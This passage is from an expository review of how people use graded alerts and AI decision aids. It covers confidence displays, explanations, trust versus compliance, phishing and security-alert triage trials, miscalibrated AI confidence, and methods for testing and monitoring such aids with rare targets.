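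Tatasciore and colleagues gave students a way to do that. In half of the missions, the display showed how the aid had scored each plan, so that students could spot a factor it had missed. The researchers compared this detailed explanation with a brief one, and "somewhat confident" advice with "highly confident" advice:

| Measure | Detailed explanation, compared with brief | "Somewhat", compared with "highly" confident |
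|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | More often | Less often |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No reliable change | More often |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher | No reliable change |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter | Longer |
| Workload | Lower | Higher |
| Rated trust | Higher | Not rated for each mission |

The labels therefore moved the students' criterion, while the explanation improved their sensitivity. The researchers had expected low confidence to prompt students to study the explanation more closely, but found no sign of this. The explanation also made students more inclined to agree with the aid, without helping them reject more of its wrong advice.

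Showing people an AI system's confidence did improve their accuracy in an experiment by Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in photographs, choosing from six labels ranked by the system. Some participants also saw each label's probability, with a green, yellow, orange or red bar. These participants chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. Always choosing the top label would have given 59%, so the probabilities mainly reduced the errors that people introduced by overruling the system. Both groups rated the system equally trustworthy on average.

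### Whether colours work by changing trust

A common explanation for all these effects is that people trust reliable alerts more and therefore respond to them more. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested this in the simulated chemical plant. The 56 participants were probably those in the first experiment of Manzey and colleagues, since the design and group sizes match. Between 10% and 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. After 100 practice containers with feedback, participants estimated how often the alarms were right and rated how much they trusted them.

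Participants learned the predictive values fairly well, though they overestimated the lowest and underestimated the two highest. Their response rate rose with the share of true alarms, but their trust was lowest when 50% of alarms were true and higher at both ends. Someone who knows that nine alarms in ten are false may say they trust the alarm because it is predictable, yet still ignore it.

Wiczorek and Manzey found a correlation of .65 between perceived reliability and response rate, .30 between perceived reliability and trust, and .35 between trust and response rate. If trust were the link between the other two, the .65 should shrink sharply once trust is taken into account. The standard formula gives the direct part:

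direct effect = (.65 − .30 × .35) / (1 − .30²) = .60

Trust accounts for only .05 of the .65, and Wiczorek and Manzey found no significant mediation. People seem to have responded mainly to how often they thought the alarm was true. However, a single rating is a rough measure of trust, and the formula assumes straight-line relationships, which fit the U-shaped ratings poorly. Wiczorek and Manzey also cite earlier experiments in which trust did appear to link reliability and behaviour.

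Another experiment suggests that errors in red and errors in green have different effects, which would not be expected if people had one general level of trust in an aid. Sixty students searched blurred images of nine digits for a 3, after seeing a red "target" cue or a green "no target" cue. In two of the four groups, green was right 90% of the time, but red was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Students with the more accurate red cue were more willing to say "no target" after a green cue than they had been without any cue. For students with the less accurate red cue, green had no reliable effect on this willingness, although it was just as accurate.

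For the other two groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of green and held red at 90%. The students' response to red did not reliably change. This result fits the earlier findings that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. People often notice false alarms more easily than misses, but that cannot fully explain the result, because these students saw a cue and received feedback on every trial. Each group had only about 15 students, so the study could have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance.

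This may be why predictive values were so useful in the drone experiment. Nearly half of the weaker aid's alerts were false, which could easily have made students doubt the aid even when it gave no alert. Students who knew that it was right 92% of the time when it gave no alert had a reason to trust it in those cases.

Trust ratings did not always match behaviour in other studies either. When participants in the 2014 Berlin experiment could check the alerts, they trusted graded alerts more than binary ones but made no fewer errors with them. Zhou's students tended to trust the graded alert most at 70% reliability, but did not detect reliably more with it. To learn whether operators will act on a red alert, evaluators should therefore count their responses, and use trust ratings to learn whether operators find the system acceptable.

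### Security analysts sorting alerts

Analysts in security operations centres sort large numbers of possible attacks, most of them harmless. The best evidence on how they use an aid comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. Some worked without the agent, while others saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. This second group also learned that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

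The agent made no errors on the original emails, so Bono altered some verdicts to create them. The analysts judged these shares of emails to be malicious:

| Agent's verdict | Emails in each queue | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 4 | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 1 | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 19 | 14% | 35% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 1 | 54% | 83% |

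At these rates, analysts in both groups would find about 4.1 of the 5 malicious emails in a queue, and those with the agent would raise about 3 false alarms instead of 7. But analysts with the agent missed 46% of the threats that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without it. Knowing that one cleared email in 20 was malicious did not make them search carefully enough to find it. Every analyst who saw the verdicts also saw the predictive values, so the trial cannot show whether they would have missed more threats without those values.

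Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. This would save 20 of the 25 reviews. However, analysts using the agent still caught about half of its misses, so at the error rate in the trial, skipping would let through one more threat for every 37 cleared emails. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed threat could do.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of supporting the aid's recommendations. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students judged 65% of alerts correctly with a confidence display alone, 71% with a short written reason, and 82% with both. They judged 78% correctly with a display that showed what would have changed the recommendation, but it took the longest and was the most demanding. Each person judged only four alerts with each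 display, and Rajhans did not test the aid without any support. The results agree with Tatasciore and colleagues' finding that people benefit more from reasons they can examine than from confidence alone.

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) watched people with technical backgrounds sort simulated alerts. They report that people who received misleading advice early stayed sceptical after the automated aid improved, while frequent high-confidence advice led others to accept it with little scrutiny. These findings are plausible but weakly supported, because they do not report the number of participants or any statistical tests. Everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have received misleading advice early.

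No people took part in the evaluation by Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They applied fixed decision rules to a public set of network records and counted a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The cost rule then puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With one of their two detection models, the results were:

| Simulated rule | Missed attacks | False alarms |
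|---|---|---|
| Act at 70% or more, uncorrected confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Act at 50% or more, uncorrected confidence | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Act at 9% or more, corrected confidence | 2,286 | 20,396 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir attribute the 70% rule to analysts who see a poorly designed confidence display, and the 9% rule to analysts who see a well-designed one. But they assumed both behaviours, and most of the difference probably comes from the lower threshold. The simulation does illustrate why analysts need an instruction along with a percentage. An analyst may dismiss an alert marked "15%" as unlikely, although at these costs it is well worth acting on.

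### When the displayed confidence is wrong

An aid can display more or less confidence than its accuracy justifies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested both cases in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw the AI system's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time in every condition, but the average confidence it displayed was 60% (underconfident), 70% (matching its accuracy) or 80% (overconfident).

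In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback. In the second, they received feedback during practice and a message that the system was underconfident, accurate or overconfident. The last two columns show how many percentage points participants gained by seeing the system's answers:

| Average confidence shown | Noticed the mismatch, no warning | Noticed it, with warning | Gain, no warning | Gain, with warning |
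|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 76% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% | – | – | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 26% | 74% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

An error of ten points in the displayed confidence removed about 40% of the benefit, and most people did not notice the error. People accepted more wrong advice when the displayed confidence was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low. The warning helped people recognise the problem but did not significantly improve their results. People who knew that the system was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. Lower trust may partly explain this, because they trusted the system's answers less, and participants with less trust tended to reject more correct advice.

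The wording of the overconfidence warning may have contributed. Its example described a system that displayed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points would trust the system too little. A direct correction would have been more useful: "When the display shows 80%, the system is right about 70% of the time."

People can also learn the correction from experience if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI system was right, using only its displayed confidence. The system was right half the time, and participants learned the truth after each of 50 trials. Accuracy rose as follows:

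| Displayed confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If the display shows confidence c, the person believes that the system is right with probability v, where

ln[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c/(1 − c)]

Here, b is the person's general tendency to believe the system, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the gap between v and what happened. Participants started with a b of about 0.6, so they read a displayed 50% as about 65%. To correct for an overconfident system, they mostly needed to lower b. When the display was reversed, so that high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, w had to become negative, and 44% of participants failed to learn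 this.

This was an easy setting for learning. Participants had no other task, and half of the system's answers were wrong, so they saw errors often. At the airport in the earlier example, about one in 1,900 bags that trigger no alert contains a threat. An officer would rarely encounter such an error and would learn of it only if someone later found the threat.

### What to tell operators, and when

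Before operators start, they should learn the predictive value of every level, including the lowest, at the base rate they will meet at work. Counts are probably clearer than percentages, since Du and colleagues cite research showing that people reason more accurately with them. Each figure should also come with an action. For the four-level aid from the Berlin plant, at a base rate of 1%, the instructions might read:

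| Light | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Red | About 1 in 7 has a fault | Check before repairing |
| Amber | About 1 in 43 has a fault | Check if you have time |
| Yellow | About 1 in 200 has a fault | Continue |
| Green | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 has a fault | Continue |

The actions depend on how harmful errors would be, so a plant where a miss is catastrophic would need stricter actions. Hit and correct-rejection rates belong in the technical documentation, where evaluators can use them to recalculate the predictive values.

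Practice with feedback should follow, but this is difficult when targets are rare. A realistic session of 100 containers would contain about one fault, while a session with 30 faults would teach operators that red is nearly always right. A trainer can use the larger number to give operators practice with faults, then tell them plainly that faults and true alerts will be much less common at work. No experiment described here has tested how well operators adjust.

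Operators should also know that several errors in a row can be normal. If one red alert in seven is true, almost half of all operators will find that their first five are all false (0.86⁵ = 47%). If they haven't been told this, they may conclude that the aid is broken.

The instructions should stay visible while operators work, and a live confidence display is worth adding if its levels differ enough to change what operators do. Someone must compare the displayed figures with the outcomes and correct the figures when they drift. If a fall in the base rate reduces the share of red alerts that are correct from 88% to 64%, operators who still repair every red container will make three times as many unnecessary repairs per red alert.

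Small samples can make these updates misleading. If 14% of red alerts are true, the share in a batch of 20 will often fall between 0% and 30%, while in a batch of 500 it will usually be within three points of the true value. Estimating the miss rate for green takes far more cases, and someone has to check a random sample of them because misses otherwise go unnoticed. Finding no faults in 300 green containers is still consistent with a rate of 1 in 100, and it takes about 3,000 containers with no faults to support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000.

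The old counts become unreliable as soon as the aid's software or thresholds change. Before their next shift, operators should be told of the change and given provisional figures from tests of the new version, along with a date by which they will receive figures from their own workplace.

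## Testing a graded alert before use

Tests of the aid alone can measure the predictive value of each level, but not whether people will do better with those levels than with a simpler alarm. To find that out, an evaluator needs participants, several versions of the aid and far more cases than most experiments have used.

### What to compare it with

The evaluator should compare the graded alert with the person alone, the aid alone and two binary alarms, using the same kinds of cases throughout.

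Without an unaided group, an evaluator cannot tell whether the aid helps. In *Separation Management*, written for the FAA, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) reviewed experiments on imperfect aids and had to drop four that lacked a comparable unaided condition. Patterson and Kunar also had no unaided group. Their participants missed more of the cancers that the aid had not flagged than of those it had flagged, but this could mean that flags helped, that missing flags did harm, or both.

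Evaluators can score the aid alone on recorded cases, without recruiting participants. If they don't, they may judge a person and aid successful as a pair when the person is making the aid's answers worse, as the students did in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

One of the binary alarms should use the graded alert's first threshold, so that both alert on exactly the same cases. Without this alarm, the evaluator may credit the levels with a benefit that any alert from this aid would have brought.

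The other binary alarm should be conservative, with its threshold set by the cost rule for the workplace's base rate. Without this alarm, as in the first Berlin comparison, testers may credit the graded levels with an improvement that came from a better threshold.

When the same people try several versions, the order can matter more than the design. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had 56 students judge whether bars were short or long. A red or green cue, right 95% of the time, helped on some trials, and some displays also had a line marking the boundary between short and long. The line made no clear difference to how efficiently students used the cue, but students who began with the harder bars used it more efficiently with whichever display they saw second. An evaluator should therefore give each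 version to a separate group, or vary the order and check whether it changes the result.

### What to measure

The main results are the hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′ of the person and the aid together. Percentage correct is a poor substitute, partly because it depends on which non-targets the evaluator counts. Rein and colleagues estimated that an aid must be right about 65% of the time to improve performance, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. They also assessed software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to pass too close. Its percentage correct was above the interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none. The evaluator should decide before the test which cases count as non-targets.

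The response rate at each level shows whether operators use the levels. If they act on amber and yellow equally often, the boundary between the two isn't helping them. Where operators also have an image, the evaluator should count responses to targets and non-targets separately at each level to see whether operators use the image as well as the alert.

An aid's effect on response time can differ from its effect on accuracy. In Kneeland and colleagues' experiment, when short and long bars were equally common, the cue added about 0.1 seconds to responses that otherwise took about 0.7 seconds. Without the line, average d′ was 1.96 with the cue and 1.73 without the cue, although the evidence for that difference was weak. An evaluator would reject this aid based on speed alone but might accept it based on d′ alone.

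The test should also include the operator's other work. In the studies that Rein and colleagues collected, people did better with the aid in all 19 comparisons where they had only one task, but they did worse with it in 9 of the 12 comparisons that measured a lower-priority task among several. All nine come from two flight simulations with aids that were right 60% to 80% of the time, so the aids' low accuracy may explain part of the difference.

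Finally, the evaluator should score the cases where the aid is wrong separately. The figures in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 cases, 100 of them with a target, judged by people with and without a graded alert:

| Cases (invented figures) | Number | Correct without aid | Correct with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets at red, amber or yellow | 90 | 63 (70%) | 81 (90%) |
| Targets at green | 10 | 7 (70%) | 3 (30%) |
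| Non-targets at red, amber or yellow | 300 | 270 (90%) | 255 (85%) |
| Non-targets at green | 600 | 540 (90%) | 582 (97%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 921 (92%) |

Overall, the hit rate rises from 70% to 84%, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 7%, and d′ rises from 1.81 to 2.47. But people now miss seven of the ten targets at green instead of three. They detect 18 more targets at the other levels, so the aid increases the total harm from misses if missing a target at green is more than 4.5 times as harmful as missing one at another level.

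Real aids can have the same effect. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* describes an experiment in which people found 81% of targets without an aid. With an aid, they found 97% of the targets it marked and 56% of those it did not. If such an aid marked 80% of targets, the overall hit rate would rise to 89%, and reporting only this figure would hide the loss on unmarked targets.

### How many trials the test needs

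Targets at green are the hardest cases to collect. The number of trials needed to observe n targets at a given level is

trials = n / (base rate × share of all targets at that level)

In the four-level Berlin example, 1 of the 30 faulty containers in every 100 is green. Observing 30 such containers therefore takes 30 / (0.30 × 1/30) = 3,000 trials. At a base rate of 1%, it takes 90,000:

| Level | Trials to observe 30 faulty containers, 30% base rate | At 1% |
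|---|---|---|
| Red | 214 | 6,400 |
| Amber | 333 | 10,000 |
| Yellow | 500 | 15,000 |
| Green | 3,000 | 90,000 |

At six containers a minute, testing each version of the aid takes a little over eight hours for 3,000 trials and 250 hours for 90,000.

Thirty faults also give an imprecise estimate. If people catch half of them, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 32% to 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 60% to 40% between two versions, the evaluator needs about 95 faults at green for each version. Collecting that many takes roughly 9,500 trials per version at a base rate of 30%, or 285,000 at 1%.

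These calculations treat every answer as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. Testing one participant on 30 faults therefore provides much less information about operators in general than testing 30 participants on one fault each. Each of Patterson and Kunar's participants saw only ten unflagged cancers, so a single answer changed that person's miss rate by ten percentage points.

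Some kinds of target can be even rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* gives the example of architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. An evaluator would need at least 60,000 ordinary mammograms to collect 30 examples, which would then be divided among the alert levels.

### Making rare targets more common

Few evaluators can run tests of this size. The usual remedy is to raise the base rate of targets, but this changes how people behave. Kneeland and colleagues made long bars either 10% or 50% of the total. When long bars were rare, students clearly leaned towards answering "short", with an average response criterion of 0.57, compared with 0.02 when the two lengths were equally common. They also answered faster, in 0.46 seconds instead of 0.74. The coloured cue appeared an average of 0.68 seconds after the bar, though the delay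 varied widely. Students would therefore have answered before seeing the cue on about half of the trials when long bars were rare, compared with a third when both lengths were equally common. Raising the base rate can therefore make people use an aid more than they would at work.

Testing only with frequent targets can also hide how much an aid harms or helps detection. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, studied marks on images modelled on mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students searched for a letter T, present in either 50% or 10% of the images. They were more likely to miss a target that the aid had not marked, and this effect was larger at 10%. A second experiment tested an aid that showed its result only after the student had selected a place. This aid did not increase misses, and it brought a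 small benefit at 10% but not at 50%.

The effect may depend on the task. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found no increase in misses for rare targets when people searched for a range of cancers with an aid. An evaluator can check whether the base rate matters by running the test at two rates, such as 30% and 10%. If the ranking of the versions changes, or the gap between them grows, the result may not hold at 1%.

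*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. A practice block in which half of the images contain a target resembles such a burst, so it could make misses look rarer at the start of the test.

Another remedy is to seed real work with known targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. A message revealed that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. Six of the radiologists later judged all 100 cases in one laboratory session:

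| Setting | Cases with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal screening | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

Only the difference in misses was significant, not the one in false alarms. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal screening were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. A more cautious criterion probably explains only part of the difference in misses. If d′ had stayed at its laboratory value of about 1.8, a fall in false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses to about 17%, not 30%. With only 50 cancers, chance could explain some of the rest, as could other differences between a clinic and a three-hour test.

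Seeding also lets an evaluator include extra targets at green without distorting the overall hit rate. The evaluator uses recorded cases to measure the share of all targets that falls at each level, and the test to measure the share that people catch at each level. Multiplying the two shares for each level and adding the results gives the team's hit rate. However, too many seeded targets will make green less reliable than it would be in use. At a 1% base rate, 4,400 of every 10,000 containers are green, and about 3 of those are faulty. Adding 30 faulty ones makes green wrong about ten times as often, and operators who notice will start checking green containers.

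Pooling results from many people or workplaces raises the number of rare cases without changing the base rate. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. But players have less training than screeners and much less at stake. An evaluator who pools workplaces should also keep each one's results visible, because a level that is reliable overall can be misleading at some of them.

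### How common shortcuts affect the result

Most experiments on graded alerts share a few weaknesses, which an evaluator's own test may repeat.

A test with few participants can easily miss a real difference between graded and binary alerts, making them seem equally good. When a small test does find a statistically significant difference, the measured difference tends to be larger than the real one.

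Testing an aid on students probably exaggerates its benefit, because students usually know less about the task than professionals do and so have more to gain from help. Five of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed used only students, and one used certified air traffic controllers.

If targets are more frequent in a test than in real use, more of the alerts will be correct. This probably improves the results of the liberal binary alarm most, because when targets are rare, nearly all of its alerts would be false and operators might ignore them. The test could therefore underestimate the advantage of a graded alert over that alarm, and overestimate how many targets people would find with either.

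Short sessions can bias the comparison in either direction. People have more to learn with four levels than with two, which puts the graded alert at a disadvantage early on. But a short session leaves little time for operators to become tired, grow used to a reliable green or lose patience with false ambers.

A test with fixed error rates that participants know in advance favours graded alerts, because each level keeps the meaning they have learned. At work, what an alert level means can change without anyone telling the users. An evaluator can test how people handle such a change by changing the base rate partway through a session and measuring how long they take to adjust.

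### Signs that a level has lost its meaning

After the aid enters use, someone should record how often each level appears, how often operators act on it and how often it turns out to be true. The combination of changes helps to identify the cause:

| Change | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Red appears less often and is true less often | Targets have become rarer |
| Red appears more often but is true less often | A fault in the aid, a software change or a new kind of harmless case |
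| Red is true as often as before, but operators act on it less | Overload, or lost confidence after a run of false alerts |
| Operators respond to amber and yellow equally often | They are treating the two as one level |

The frequency of each level is the quickest sign because it can be measured before the true outcomes are known. In the Berlin example, red appears for 16% of containers when the base rate is 30%, about 7% when it is 10%, and about 3% when it is 1%.

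A predictive value below a set limit should trigger a review. If red alerts should be correct 88% of the time and 200 appear each month, a monthly figure below about 83% would rarely occur by chance. When the figure falls that low, reviewers should find out what changed before they move a threshold.

The records will be least complete for green. In breast screening, Patterson and Kunar point out, a radiologist may learn of a miss only if the patient develops symptoms before the next routine check. Evaluators can supplement random checks with seeded cases, which Evans and colleagues suggest making a routine part of quality audits. Seeding is more useful for measuring misses than for preventing them, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what two independent readers achieved. If operators begin to miss more of the seeded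 targets at green, they may have come to treat "no target found" as "safe", even if the aid has not changed.
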